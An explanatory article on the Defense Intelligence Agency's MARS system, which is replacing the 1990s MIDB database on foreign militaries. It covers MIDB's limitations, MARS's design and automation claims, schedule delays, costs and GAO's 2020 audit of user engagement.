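# MARS: the Defense Intelligence Agency's machine-assisted replacement for its database on foreign militaries

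## What foundational military intelligence is and why its database needed replacing

The Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) is a cloud-based system that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has been developing since 2018 to replace its Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). MIDB dates from the 1990s and stores information about other countries' armed forces and facilities, such as which units exist and where they are, what equipment they have, how long a runway is, and what a factory makes. Planners, targeting staffs and analysts across the Defense Department look up this information, often through other software that draws on the database.

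Much about both systems is classified. The fullest public account of why MIDB needed a successor is *Defense Intelligence* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. GAO read program documents and interviewed officials at DIA and at the organizations that use its data, so much of the audit's description of MIDB relies on what those officials said.

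DIA is the Defense Department's agency for intelligence on foreign militaries. It dates from 1961, and according to DIA's *Roles and Missions*, half of its workforce is outside the Washington area, some of it at military headquarters and embassies. DIA calls the material in MIDB foundational military intelligence. This is the standing body of all-source intelligence on other countries' forces, equipment and infrastructure. To produce it, analysts combine satellite images, intercepted signals, accounts from human informants and any other available information. Former DIA analyst Derek Grossman, in *Explaining the DIA's Critical Role in National Security* (2019), also counts logistics, arms sales, weapons procurement and emerging strategic technologies as part of it.

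### Records, reports and assessments

The record for a hypothetical airfield might give its name and coordinates, the length and surface of its runway, its fuel tanks and aircraft shelters, and the squadron stationed there. Someone planning an air mission would check the record for nearby air defenses. A targeting officer would want the exact position of the fuel tanks, while a staff officer preparing an evacuation might care only whether a transport aircraft can land. All of them would probably rely on the entry without going back to the original photographs.

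A new intelligence report describes what was observed at a particular time. Suppose a satellite passes over the airfield on a Tuesday and an analyst counts twelve unfamiliar fighters. Nobody has to revise that report later. The database record describes the airfield as it is now, so someone has to decide whether the fighters are visiting or have moved in, and update the record if they have moved in. A finished assessment goes further and argues for a judgment, for instance that the country is preparing an air campaign. DIA writes those as well; Grossman mentions its unclassified assessment of Russian military capabilities. Assessments are written for people to read, but software also uses the records, so details such as coordinates have to be in the right fields.

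The US Marine Corps' *1999 Command and Control Applications Compendium of Systems* describes one way that information from a report could reach MIDB. Defense Department analysts used a shared system to report what they saw in satellite and aerial imagery. When a report contained a nomination for a new target, authorized users checked the nomination, added it to that system's own database and could then send it to MIDB for inclusion. Information reached MIDB by this route only if people completed each step.

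On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it to be the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to a House committee in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). An intelligence officer had the right street address for the headquarters but used an unsuitable map technique to turn it into coordinates, and picked the wrong building. Staff then checked several databases for embassies, hospitals or schools nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away, although US officials had visited the new building. Investigators later found a 1997 intelligence report that mentioned the correct address in passing, but nobody had entered it in a database.

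Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre told the same committee, in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999), that the "no strike" system, meant to keep bombs away from protected sites, was inadequate because it depended on databases that staff had not kept up to date. Neither official named MIDB, and Tenet spoke of multiple databases in the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. The case is therefore not direct evidence against MIDB, but it does show that one outdated entry can have serious consequences.

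Tenet's account also suggests that old technology was not the only problem. He said that the agencies had long given database upkeep a low priority, that it was often the first activity they cut when resources were tight, and that staff widely saw the work as unrewarding. The databases existed to catalog targets, so embassies, which were not targets, got little attention. Faster software would make upkeep easier, but it would not by itself lead anyone to treat a foreign embassy's change of address as important.

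### Who writes the records and who uses them

The best-known part of foundational military intelligence is the order of battle, which describes an armed force's organization, command structure, strength, location and equipment. The entry for a tank brigade, for example, would show which division it belongs to, how many soldiers and tanks it has, and the location of its barracks. The entry would also link to others, because the barracks is a facility with its own record.

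DIA officials sort the people and organizations around these records into three roles, which GAO sets out:

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Supplies source data | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides imagery and maps |
| Producer | Writes and updates the authoritative records | A military service's intelligence center, such as the National Air and Space Intelligence Center |
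| Consumer | Uses the records | Planners at a combatant command |

A combatant command is a US military headquarters responsible for operations in one region, as Central Command is for the Middle East, or for one function, as Transportation Command is for moving troops and cargo. The commands fill all three roles. For the invented airfield, a command's own reconnaissance might supply the picture, its analysts might update the entry, and its planners might use the result.

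An authoritative record is one written by an organization responsible for that subject, and other users and systems treat it as the official version. MIDB's rules allow only certain defense organizations to write or update records, each in specific areas of intelligence. This helps control quality and saves a pilot from having to choose between conflicting records of the same runway. However, a knowledgeable officer outside the responsible organization cannot correct a mistake directly.

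Official status also doesn't make an entry true. In the Belgrade case, according to Tenet, reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had put into the database for the same target. The two matched, but Tenet called the check circular.

Users also work on separate networks. The *Weapon Systems Intelligence Integration (WSII) Handbook* (1999), a US Air Force guide, describes the two main classified ones: the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), which DIA runs to carry top-secret intelligence, and SIPRNet, the Pentagon's widely used network for information classified up to Secret. Moving data between networks of different classification levels, known as cross-domain transfer, requires special controls because a careless transfer could expose a secret source. Someone working on SIPRNet cannot use a correction made on JWICS until it has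 been transferred. GAO found that MIDB could make such transfers only in a limited manner.

### What was wrong with MIDB

MIDB was itself a modernization project. According to the Air Force handbook, US intelligence systems in the 1991 Gulf War used different communications protocols and incompatible software, and they soon overloaded the available circuits. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry ordered the department to choose which command and intelligence systems to keep and to eliminate the rest by fiscal year 1997. The department kept MIDB, which took over the order-of-battle, equipment and facility holdings of an earlier Integrated Data Base and absorbed several smaller files, including those on ports, military facilities, radar and other electronic emitters, and target materials. For the first time, the national database and the tactical systems of the Navy, Air Force and Marine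 Corps had a common structure.

Sources disagree about MIDB's age. C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, wrote in August 2018 that MIDB was built 20 years earlier, which would mean 1998. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, which looks ahead to early 2026, gives its age as more than 30 years. Documents from the 1990s support the earlier date. *Migration Systems/Applications* (1995), a Defense Department list of systems it had chosen to keep, included MIDB as of June 27, 1995. *Mass Storage Prototype* (Riesig and Fralick, 1998) describes a project from September 1995 to September 1998 in which engineers connected a search tool to MIDB and then had to deal with a major redesign of the database's internal structure. MIDB was therefore an official program by mid-1995 and a working database by 1998 at the latest. Some people may count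 from 1998 because of the redesign, but that is a guess.

By the time DIA began work on MARS, MIDB had drawn many complaints. The most basic was that people had to type or edit each entry by hand, and there was more information than they could enter. Route Fifty's June 2019 article *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* quotes Tom Dillaplain, who managed the requirements for MARS, as saying that DIA had access to a great deal of information, "but we can only display what the analyst puts in the database." Dillaplain said that even four times as many analysts could not keep up.

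The form of the records was a second limitation. DIA's director, Lt. Gen. Scott Berrier, said in November 2023 that a MIDB record might contain a satellite photo with an Excel spreadsheet to explain it, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances. Terry Busch, the MARS program manager in 2018, asked C4ISRNET to picture a spreadsheet in which each column is a factory. An analyst can see that the factory exists, but real factories have people coming and going and goods being shipped out, and the questions worth asking are about change, such as "Why hasn’t it made anything in six months?" Analysts can't answer that from a record that holds only the latest description and no history of activity.

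MIDB had the same problem with order of battle, which GAO reported it could track only statically. If the imaginary tank brigade leaves its barracks at night, a static entry still shows it there until a producer learns of the move and edits the record. That may be adequate for peacetime planning, which depends on the brigade's barracks and usual equipment, but it is a poor guide to a force on the move.

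GAO also found that MIDB lacked the capacity to store all the information that military users needed, and that it held no information in areas such as cyberspace and space. The cyberspace gap is easy to understand because MIDB was designed before the military was much concerned with cyberspace and, as Dillaplain noted, cyber operations require a detailed picture of how networks and facilities connect. The space gap is more puzzling because the 1999 Air Force handbook lists a "Space Data Base" among the files that MIDB took in. Either those holdings later went elsewhere, or they were too thin or too old to meet the needs of 2020. GAO's statement is more recent, and it is safer to read it as describing MIDB in 2020 than its whole history.

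It is hard to tell how serious these problems were in practice, because GAO published no figures for the share of records that were out of date or the amount of data that MIDB had to leave out. Dillaplain and Busch, who gave the most vivid descriptions, were also running the program to replace MIDB, so they may have had an interest in stressing its faults. Still, their account agrees with the auditors' on the main points, and Tenet had described the neglect of database upkeep almost two decades before MARS had a budget.

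### Why DIA could not switch it off

Despite these faults, MIDB was hard to replace because of the systems connected to it. Defense officials told GAO that there were hundreds of these, used for intelligence, planning and operations, and that all of them would eventually have to connect to MARS.

One system that draws on MIDB is the Joint Targeting Toolbox, a collection of programs that help the armed services select and develop targets together. Another is the Distributed Common Ground System, which receives and processes intelligence from aircraft, satellites and other sensors and passes the results to users across the services. Many people who rely on MIDB may never open it, because they see its contents inside tools like these. If the connection fails, the tool loses its data on foreign forces and facilities. Officials told GAO that keeping MIDB running until MARS could effectively replace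 it was crucial, particularly for targeting.

Changing the database can disrupt the systems that use it, as happened with a 1990s search tool that Riesig and Fralick describe. The tool let users query several intelligence databases at once, and its engineers had built a layer of mappings between it and the databases so that a change in one would not break the rest. Upgrades to two imagery databases caused almost no disruption, but the redesign of MIDB forced the engineers to rework that part of the mappings, though they could keep the program code. MARS was a bigger change because it would replace MIDB with a different database for hundreds of systems, some of which would need significant modernization before they could use what it offered.

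DIA therefore planned to run the two systems in parallel for several years. According to *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base*, a trade commentary from OODA Loop, this would continue until the agency had tested the new core and certified it as trustworthy. In the meantime, MIDB would get only the limited software enhancements it needed to keep working, and DIA set aside no resources for significant upgrades. This avoided paying to modernize a system the agency meant to retire, but it left military users dependent on MIDB, with most of its defects, until MARS arrived.

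## How MARS stores, connects and analyzes intelligence

MARS has a shared data environment and two modules that analysts use to work with the data. The data environment prepares and links data for software, analysts and machine learning. The Infrastructure module covers facilities like the imaginary airfield, as well as roads and information technology. The Order of Battle module covers forces like the tank brigade. DIA originally planned five modules and is now adding space separately from these two. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, covers the space work in its article *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space*. In the article, Kathy Bukolt, who leads the MARS program office, describes the space work at one point as something MARS can already do and at another as still in development.

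MARS runs in the cloud, where computing capacity can grow with the data, and people use it through a web browser. Public sources contain no full technical description of how data moves through it. GAO's 2020 audit and interviews with officials cover some steps in detail and others hardly at all.

### From a new report to an updated record

DIA intends MARS to take in text, images, audio and intercepted signals automatically. These could include a satellite photograph of the airfield and a local newspaper report from the same week that mentions new fighters there. GAO reported that the agency also planned to use publicly available information, which MIDB did not contain. Berrier said in November 2023 that the sources would include information that the agency buys or steals (Edwards, *Lt. Gen. Scott Berrier on Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System*, 2024).

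According to C4ISRNET's *4 big problems the intelligence community faces* (2019), MARS would index images and video that other agencies store and give users links to them, so large files could stay where they are. For example, an airfield's record might link to a photo on a server at the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. This would save a great deal of storage, but only users with permission to open a file could use its link.

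MARS needs consistent labels to combine data from different owners, but Busch said in 2019 that the Defense Department had 1,300 different data standards. DIA's answer is a "thin data model", which GAO describes as roughly 10 tags for each data set that passes between MARS and another system. The tags don't describe everything in the data set, and the fewer DIA requires, the more likely other organizations are to supply them. The list of tags is not public, but it might include type of object, location, date, source and classification. Ten tags may be too few for some purposes. For example, they could help an analyst find two data sets on runways, but the analyst still couldn't readily compare the runway surfaces if the data sets code them differently.

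MARS must then link the new information to the right record, but public sources do not describe how it does this. A person or a program has to decide whether the airfield in the newspaper is the one in the database, and whether the fighters belong to a squadron that already has an entry. A wrong match would put one unit's aircraft in another unit's record, and a missed match could create a second entry for the same squadron.

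One contract gives an idea of what DIA wanted here. Defense Advancement's *Force Element Tracking & Identity Platform for the Defense Intelligence Agency* carries an announcement by BigBear.ai, a US software company, that it had won a one-year award to track foreign forces in and out of their bases. Its software would compare an unknown deployed force with existing order-of-battle records and pick the most likely identity. Janes, a publisher of military reference data, said it would supply open-source information through BigBear.ai. Both companies were advertising their products, and neither announcement shows that the function was ever used.

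The role of analyst review is almost as unclear. In AFCEA's *DIA Updates Systems, Strategy and Organization Structure*, Berrier recalled the days of pencils, cards and spreadsheets and said of record updates that "with MARS it happens automatically." Bukolt later described analysts going into the data environment and changing records themselves. Both could be right if software handles routine changes and people handle the rest, but no official has said publicly which changes need a person's approval. This is a serious gap because other users treat the records as authoritative.

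Van Hendrey, the program manager in 2021, compared MARS's display to Google Maps in AFCEA's *DIA Poised to Release Next MARS Program Product*. The Order of Battle module's first release showed the hierarchy of foreign units, their locations and their assigned equipment, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Intelligence Agency continues progress on MARS database* (2021). An analyst could presumably find a tank brigade on a map, see which division it belongs to and check how many tanks it has. DIA also intended the module to follow moving forces with real-time data, but no public source confirms that it now does.

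MARS has to deliver records to the targeting and planning tools that depend on them. DIA planned to do this through application programming interfaces, which let one program request data directly from another. A targeting tool could request the position of an airfield's fuel tanks each time it needed it, instead of relying on an old copy. Busch said in 2019 that DIA would release the MARS interface to the public in summer 2020, but later accounts do not mention whether it did.

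### What "machine-assisted" means

The phrase could describe anything from a better search tool to software that writes intelligence judgments. At least five functions are worth separating because the evidence for them varies so much.

Search is the best documented of MARS's functions. Bukolt, a former analyst, told AFCEA that research used to be a "hunter-gatherer" job in which analysts had to know every database that might hold something useful. With MARS, Bukolt said, the information is one or two clicks away. The main evidence for automated ingest is DIA's June 3, 2020, announcement, which Intelligence Community News' *DIA MARS project makes progress* quotes. DIA said that the first Infrastructure release took in several sources of data and applied analytics to them.

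| Function | What it could do for the airfield | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated ingest | Take in a new report without retyping | DIA reported it for several infrastructure sources in 2020; the full extent is unknown |
| Search across repositories | Find what several databases hold on the airfield | In use, according to Bukolt |
| Anomaly alerts | Flag an unusual number of aircraft | Planned in 2020; Berrier described alerts in 2023 but gave no example |
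| Algorithms that analysts bring | Run an analyst's own aircraft-counting program on the images | A design aim in 2018; no public example |
| Automated judgment | Conclude that the squadron has moved in | No public evidence of use |

Busch's example of a factory that has made nothing for six months shows how these functions might work together. To notice that production has stopped, MARS would need a history of activity, such as truck traffic and shipments, and some idea of the normal level. DIA planned for this. GAO found that users had asked to see facilities' operating patterns over time so that they could recognize normal operations. Software could then alert an analyst when activity fell. The alert would not show whether the cause was a strike, a shortage of parts or a move to another site, so an analyst would still have to answer Busch's question of why the factory had stopped.

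In 2018 Busch told C4ISRNET that the program's job was to make the data usable by algorithms, not to create the algorithms, which was largely up to the analysts who used the system. In FedTech's *DoDIIS 2019* (2019), Busch said that MARS would produce analysis, and added, "It’s finished intelligence." At the time, DIA also expected MARS to produce a virtual model of an enemy's surroundings, in which planners could run quick simulations before sending orders.

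The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The 2018 description fits the documented functions better, and nothing in the public record shows MARS producing a finished assessment by itself. Busch may have meant that analysts would use MARS to produce finished work, or may have been promoting the system to the possible contractors in the conference audience. Public sources give no model architectures or error rates for MARS, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its assistance comes from machine learning and how much from ordinary database software.

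### What DIA's performance figures measure

DIA said in June 2020 that the first Infrastructure release gave users 50 times more data and that updating related records now took minutes instead of hours. The comparison is presumably with MIDB, but DIA did not explain whether it had counted records, sources or bytes. The measure matters because one high-resolution image can take up more space than thousands of text entries. Having more data also does not make a specific entry, such as an airfield's runway length, more likely to be right.

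Bukolt described a case in which analysts noticed that information about two facilities did not agree and traced the problem to a faulty source whose error had spread to hundreds of records. According to Bukolt, they corrected those records in MARS 21 hours faster than they could have in MIDB. Bukolt could not say how the error had got into MIDB or how long it had been there.

The saving is plausible. If there were 300 records, 21 hours would be about four minutes each, a reasonable time for finding an old entry and editing it by hand. But Bukolt did not give the total time in either MARS or MIDB, or say whether anyone had timed the job in the older system. It is also a single example, chosen by the head of the program.

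The example is better evidence for the value of good record-keeping than for that of artificial intelligence. By Bukolt's account, MARS presented the information more clearly and people spotted the mistake. Automation then helped remove the bad source from every record that relied on it. That is valuable, especially since old errors can easily pass from one database to another. But if the analysts had rejected the wrong source, the same ability to change hundreds of records at once could have quickly spread a new mistake.

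### Whether software can take over the work

The argument for automating this work is that more information arrives than analysts can enter, so software should take it in and organize it, analysts should be able to check the software's work, and the results should reach everyone who needs them. MIDB's backlog supports the claim that analysts can't keep up. In 2020 GAO gave reasons to doubt each of the other steps in the argument.

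Even taking in the data is difficult because it comes in different forms. A runway's length fits in a table, a chain of command is structured like a tree, and an intercepted radio call is a sound recording. GAO reported that no single data model could handle all of these, so MARS would need several at once, and that private industry had little experience combining them. By contrast, DIA's director in 2018, Lt. Gen. Robert Ashley, thought an "80 percent solution" was probably already on the market.

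DIA responded with a series of technology pilots to find out what products existed, where they fell short and how companies dealt with similar problems. It completed all the pilots it had initially planned, with mixed results. One identified a possible way to move data between classification levels. Another suggested that DIA might need outside developers for automated or machine-learning ingest, because its own developers might be unable to support it. The Army Research Laboratory gave DIA informal assessments of the demonstrations. GAO reviewed four of these but published no measurements from them. Defense officials said they might repeat some pilots to learn more.

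Six years later, a DIA spokesperson said that MARS used mostly commercial software in a modular open architecture, which is meant to let different suppliers' parts work together. The statement appears in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covers a protest by Palantir, a data-analysis company that wants to bid for the work. Palantir alleges that DIA has been trying to build the system from scratch, with unreliable results. DIA's statement contradicts the claim about building from scratch but does not directly answer the one about reliability. Palantir has a commercial interest in the complaint, and the article gives no test results from either side.

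The organizations that would use MARS disagreed about which data standards it needed. DIA had not given them a data dictionary defining each field and its permitted values, and did not plan to. Officials said that the thin data model would reduce the need for new standards and that they were discussing standards with other agencies. GAO thought it unclear how the model would work in practice. No later public source explains this, although DIA has since released both modules and must have settled on some version of the model.

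GAO also doubted that DIA could reach the level of automation it wanted, or validate the algorithms in a way that analysts would understand, because the technology was immature. DIA again cited its pilots in response. Irving Townsend, a senior DIA official, had told C4ISRNET in 2019 that neither the agency nor its analysts would accept a "black box", a system that gives an answer without showing how it got there. Contractors would have to explain their results without revealing trade secrets, but Townsend did not say how they could do this.

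If MARS flagged the factory, a list of the images and shipping records behind the alert would let an analyst check whether activity had really fallen, even without a full explanation of the model. Bukolt's story suggests that analysts can trace at least some records to their sources. It doesn't show that they can find out why an algorithm preferred one source to another, and DIA has published no validation results that would settle whether they can.

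Quality control may be the hardest problem because DIA intended to let anyone in the defense intelligence community add to or update records in MARS. A pilot or attaché who knew that a runway was closed might then be able to correct its entry without waiting for the responsible producer. But GAO could not tell how DIA would check and validate all these contributions in time.

DIA officials said they would rely heavily on automation to keep new data and records in line with existing policies, rather than change the policies. Software can reject an impossible coordinate or an entry from someone without authority to make it, but it cannot as easily determine whether twelve visiting fighters have become a permanent squadron. Keeping the existing rules, which restrict who writes records, also conflicts somewhat with opening the records to many more people. Public sources do not show how DIA resolved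 this, or whether it went ahead with wider editing at all. GAO's web page for the audit lists no follow-up on the technical risks; the one recommendation it tracks concerns the plan for engaging users.

### Getting records to the people who need them

Other agencies own many of the classification rules that control what MARS may share, so DIA cannot change them alone. GAO warned that adding more data would worsen existing difficulties, both within the US intelligence agencies and with allies. DIA officials said they were taking part in intelligence community discussions and pressing for changes. By spring 2021, according to Hendrey, representatives of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand were attending a monthly working group on MARS. Hendrey still described sharing the system's capabilities with them as something for the future.

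DIA also had to connect MARS to the hundreds of systems that used MIDB. It offered the thin data model and the general programming interfaces as partial solutions, while Pentagon officials picked several widely used systems for trial connections, or "pathfinders". Busch had estimated in 2019 that 80 percent of programs could already draw on MARS. Because the first module did not yet exist, this was a forecast of compatibility rather than a count of working connections.

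MARS also needed better cross-domain transfer than MIDB had, partly because it would handle much more data. One of the pilots had found a possible solution, but in 2021 Hendrey still listed near-real-time transfer as a challenge. Hendrey pointed out that the whole Defense Department faced the same problem and that MARS could share in any solution.

In the longer term, DIA hopes to make fewer transfers. Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* reported in October 2024 that Doug Cossa, the agency's chief information officer, expected MARS to get approval to run on SIPRNet within weeks, but hoped that DIA would eventually keep the data in one place and control who could see it there. This depends on zero trust, a security principle under which a system does not automatically trust any user or device, even one inside the network. The Pentagon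 has set itself a 2027 deadline for adopting it.

Cossa said that MARS would be the first DIA system with "fine-grained entitlements", which set access for individual people and devices. A planner might be able to open the airfield's record on an approved workstation but not on an ordinary laptop, and a colleague might not be able to open it at all. With one central copy, authorized users could see a correction without waiting for it to cross between networks, but a mistake in the permissions could expose material that separate networks now keep apart. In 2024 the single location was still a goal, and DIA was preparing to put MARS on SIPRNet in the meantime.

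GAO found that some users, especially those close to the fighting, might not have enough bandwidth for MARS, which handles far more data than MIDB and delivers it over the web. Some users also told the auditors that they had no capacity to build the extra servers MARS might require. DIA admitted in 2020 that it had no strategy yet for these problems, though officials said they were looking for one. The following spring, Hendrey again named limited and intermittent connections as an unsolved problem, and DIA has not publicly described a solution since.

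## Milestones, delays, money and oversight

DIA began releasing MARS software while many of these problems were unresolved. Early releases are normal in Agile, the development method DIA chose, in which programmers deliver software in small pieces and use feedback to decide what to build next. But they also mean that someone who says MARS is "working" could be referring to any of several milestones.

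A minimum viable product is a first working release with basic functions. It might let an analyst look up the imaginary airfield's runway, but not the history of aircraft there. A program of record is one that officials have formally approved as a continuing acquisition. The term describes the program's standing, not the quality of its software. A system reaches initial operational capability (IOC) when people can first use it for its mission, and full operational capability (FOC) when it meets its full approved requirement. An agency can therefore reach FOC sooner by approving a smaller requirement. Retiring MIDB is a separate step, after which a targeting tool could no longer use the old record of the airfield.

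| Date | Milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DIA starts developing MARS | GAO |
| May 2020 | First Infrastructure release, a minimum viable product | GAO, whose auditors saw a demonstration |
| December 2020 | Program of record | Later descriptions fit this date |
| 2021 | First Order of Battle release | C4ISRNET |
| March, probably 2024 | IOC | Bukolt, who did not name the year |
| October 2024 | Approval to run on SIPRNet expected within weeks | Cossa's forecast |
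| Early 2026 | FOC, then retirement of MIDB | Bukolt's forecast; unconfirmed |

### From experiment to program of record

In November 2020, when MARS had been in development for two years, GAO still described it as an experimental research demonstration. DIA had released the first Infrastructure module that May, and GAO's auditors saw it demonstrated in August. Defense officials told them it had only basic functions.

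MARS needed approval from the National Intelligence Acquisition Board to become a program of record. The board is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It had planned to meet in September 2020, but the pandemic delayed the meeting until late fall. The board was to review how people would use MARS, what it would cost over its lifetime and how DIA would develop the technology. If the board approved, MARS would move from the initial concept phase to "Concept Refinement and Technological Maturity", a name that suggests the technology would not yet be ready.

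DIA also had to brief the board on how it managed risk. DIA had no formal risk management process when GAO began its review in October 2019, and first gave GAO documents describing one in July 2020. Meanwhile, the Defense Digital Service, a team of technology experts that reported to the defense secretary, was making its own assessment. Pentagon officials expected it to examine whether the program office could develop the product and manage its contractors, and whether the office clearly understood what it had to deliver.

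MARS became a program of record in December 2020, with two of its five planned modules. Public evidence for the date is thin but consistent. A Defense Daily article looking ahead to early 2026 called MARS a five-year-old program, which fits a start at the end of 2020 better than one in 2018. The DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) gives no date but describes MARS as DIA's "first major system acquisition program of record." If DIA had never run such a program, it was reasonable to ask whether its program office could manage this one.

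### A finish date that moved

The Order of Battle module was first released in 2021. In a November 2023 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Berrier said MARS would reach IOC in spring 2024 and FOC in 2025. Breaking Defense (2023) and ClearanceJobs' *DIA ramps up new database on foreign military capabilities* (2023) both reported these dates from that talk.

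Bukolt later told AFCEA that MARS had reached IOC "in March of this year." This was most likely 2024, which matches Berrier's forecast. March 2025 is possible, because Bukolt also said FOC was on track for 2026, a date DIA was still giving in 2025.

After IOC, some people who needed MARS still could not use it. In October 2024, Defense One reported that it was available only in certain locations, which a DIA spokesperson declined to name. Running it on SIPRNet would make it far more widely available. Defense One and DefenseScoop's *DIA about to get authority to operate MARS capability on classified network* (2024) both described approval for this as close, but neither reported that DIA had received it. If IOC came in March 2024, a planner who worked only on SIPRNet may have waited at least another seven months for access.

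The same DIA spokesperson confirmed to Defense One that FOC had moved to 2026, about a year later than the agency had originally planned. The article gives no reason. Bukolt told AFCEA that unexpected difficulties often appear only when developers start making systems work together, which is a plausible source of delay for a database with hundreds of connections. By the time of the Defense Daily article, Bukolt was forecasting early 2026, a more precise date rather than another postponement. The length of the delay is therefore less certain, because early 2026 would be only a few months late if Berrier had meant the end of 2025.

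That date has passed, and there is no public confirmation that DIA has declared FOC or shut down MIDB. The latest evidence on either is Bukolt's forecast to Defense Daily, probably from late 2025. Palantir's 2026 protest shows there was still MARS work to compete for, but it doesn't show whether DIA has taken either step, because the agency had always intended to continue development after FOC.

Retiring MIDB could be harder than declaring FOC. Bukolt expected that analysts would be able to do all their work in MARS in 2026 and that DIA could then "sunset" the old database. But a targeting tool might still depend on MIDB after analysts have finished moving to MARS, and DIA has not said publicly how many connected systems have switched.

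### Two modules instead of five

In 2020, DIA planned modules for infrastructure, order of battle, intelligence mission data, cyberspace, and space and counterspace. Intelligence mission data is the information that weapons and sensors need to identify what they detect, such as the radar signature of a particular fighter. Only infrastructure and order of battle remain in the core of MARS, with space as a later addition. Bukolt's interview with AFCEA does not mention the intelligence mission data or cyberspace modules.

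The one-year delay understates how far MARS has fallen behind the 2020 plan. DIA expected to deliver two modules about a year late and has given no public date for completing the other three, so the overall delay can't be reduced to a single number of years. Dropping overly ambitious work can be the right choice, and DIA may have judged it better to finish the two modules most people needed, but no official has publicly explained the decision.

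The choice of what to leave out is awkward, though. The core of MARS could meet its approved requirement without a module for cyberspace or space. Those were the known gaps in MIDB, and filling them was one of the main reasons to replace it.

MARS may still have such information. ClearanceJobs reported in 2023, well after the cut, that MARS would include intelligence on cyber and space capabilities. The Infrastructure module covers information technology, so some of the cyber material may be there. The data environment is also meant to support further modules, and Bukolt said that the need for space intelligence had emerged while DIA was working with users. This explanation is slightly odd, since DIA was already planning a space module in 2020. Perhaps users persuaded the agency to bring back something it had dropped.

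### What is public about the money

The total cost of MARS is classified. ODNI was due to prepare an independent estimate of the program's lifetime cost before the 2020 board meeting, but GAO's audit gives no figure from that estimate. The dollar amounts publicly linked to MARS are for small parts of the program or for other things.

Two of the figures are for contracts. CGI, an information technology company, has a $100 million DIA task order for data work, and BigBear.ai had its one-year award for tracking foreign forces. Each contract covers one supplier's work on a particular job, so neither figure, nor their sum, is the program's budget.

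The much larger sums in Defense One's article, $890 million in 2024 and $977 million in 2025, are Pentagon requests to bring zero-trust security to networks across the whole department, not MARS funding. Cossa said DIA had put much of its own zero-trust investment into MARS but did not give an amount.

The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, initially estimated that modernizing three targeting systems to use everything MARS was supposed to offer would cost $155 million. Defense officials told GAO that the MARS program did not impose or pay this cost, and that the systems could get the data they already drew from MIDB for less.

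Multiplying the average of about $52 million per system by the hundreds of systems that use MIDB would give a meaningless total, because targeting tools probably need more from the database than most software does, and many owners may settle for a basic connection. In 2020 many commands and services had no estimate because DIA had not yet given them enough technical detail. They might also have to pay to reformat old data so that MARS could read it. Some officials hoped to save money by using MARS to replace a few older systems.

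Even so, the cost of adapting other systems affects how much the Defense Department benefits from MARS. If a command paid only for the basic connection, its targeting tool would keep working after MIDB closes, but its staff might see little more than they did before. DIA would have met its milestone, but much of the benefit would still depend on other organizations' budgets.

People's habits could also limit the benefit. GAO warned that important users might not move to MARS if it differed too much from MIDB or did not meet their requirements, and that new functions could go unused if nobody knew about them. A system just like the old one would be easy to adopt but would give people little reason to change how they work. In 2020, DIA responded to these risks by demonstrating MARS to users and talking to them often. GAO examined this outreach more closely than any other part of the program.

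### What GAO examined

The House intelligence committee asked for the audit in House Report 116-151 (2019), which accompanied a bill for the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 2018, 2019, and 2020. The request included the program's cost and schedule. Pandemic restrictions kept GAO from analyzing the classified cost and schedule data, and GAO said it would cover both topics later. GAO's web page for the audit does not mention a follow-up, but GAO could have reported elsewhere or in classified form.

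The published audit therefore mainly covers the risks facing MARS and how well DIA was listening to the system's future users. From October 2019 to November 2020, auditors read program documents, attended a town hall meeting and interviewed officials from the military services, several intelligence agencies, Britain's Defence Intelligence and nine of the 11 combatant commands. GAO's list does not include Northern Command or Space Command, which perhaps has the strongest interest of any command in the space module. GAO interviewed each organization once and did not test the software's accuracy.

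GAO judged DIA against four practices: involving users early, keeping them involved, getting their feedback on working software, and using that feedback in the next release.

DIA did well on the first. Before starting development, it held 12 multi-day workshops to find out what people needed. At one in June 2019, participants from three combatant commands, four of DIA's regional centers and other organizations spent three days on order of battle. DIA used the workshops to draw up a list of 91 capabilities and more than 900 "user stories", short descriptions of something a user needs the software to do, such as show a facility's normal operating pattern.

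Officials at six of the nine commands were satisfied with DIA's later engagement or said they had a real chance to take part, while officials at the other three were dissatisfied. Africa Command, for example, wanted DIA to respond more to the use cases it had developed and provide better updates on the program's progress. The Navy and Marine Corps worried that their limited involvement would leave MARS poorly aligned with their own modernization plans. A MARS official explained that the services produce little infrastructure analysis and would become more involved with later modules. GAO thought this generally reasonable but could not tell how DIA planned to involve the services.

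A command could also be satisfied without having influenced MARS. Five commands either had not given important input on features or did not know what had happened to the input they gave. Central Command called its relationship with DIA very collaborative, yet its officials said they had given no input on the features of the first module. MARS officials named Central Command as one of three main sources of feedback on the updates leading up to that module. Both accounts could be true if Central Command's staff tested features that others had chosen, or if GAO spoke to people who had not done the testing. If a large command on good terms with DIA could not tell whether it had shaped MARS, smaller ones probably knew even less about their own influence.

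DIA officials admitted that they had concentrated on delivering a working product by the deadline, not on explaining how they used people's suggestions. They had a brief engagement plan, a satisfaction survey and an application for tracking emailed comments, but no clear method for deciding which comments should change the software. Deciding is the difficult part because there are hundreds of requests and limited programming time.

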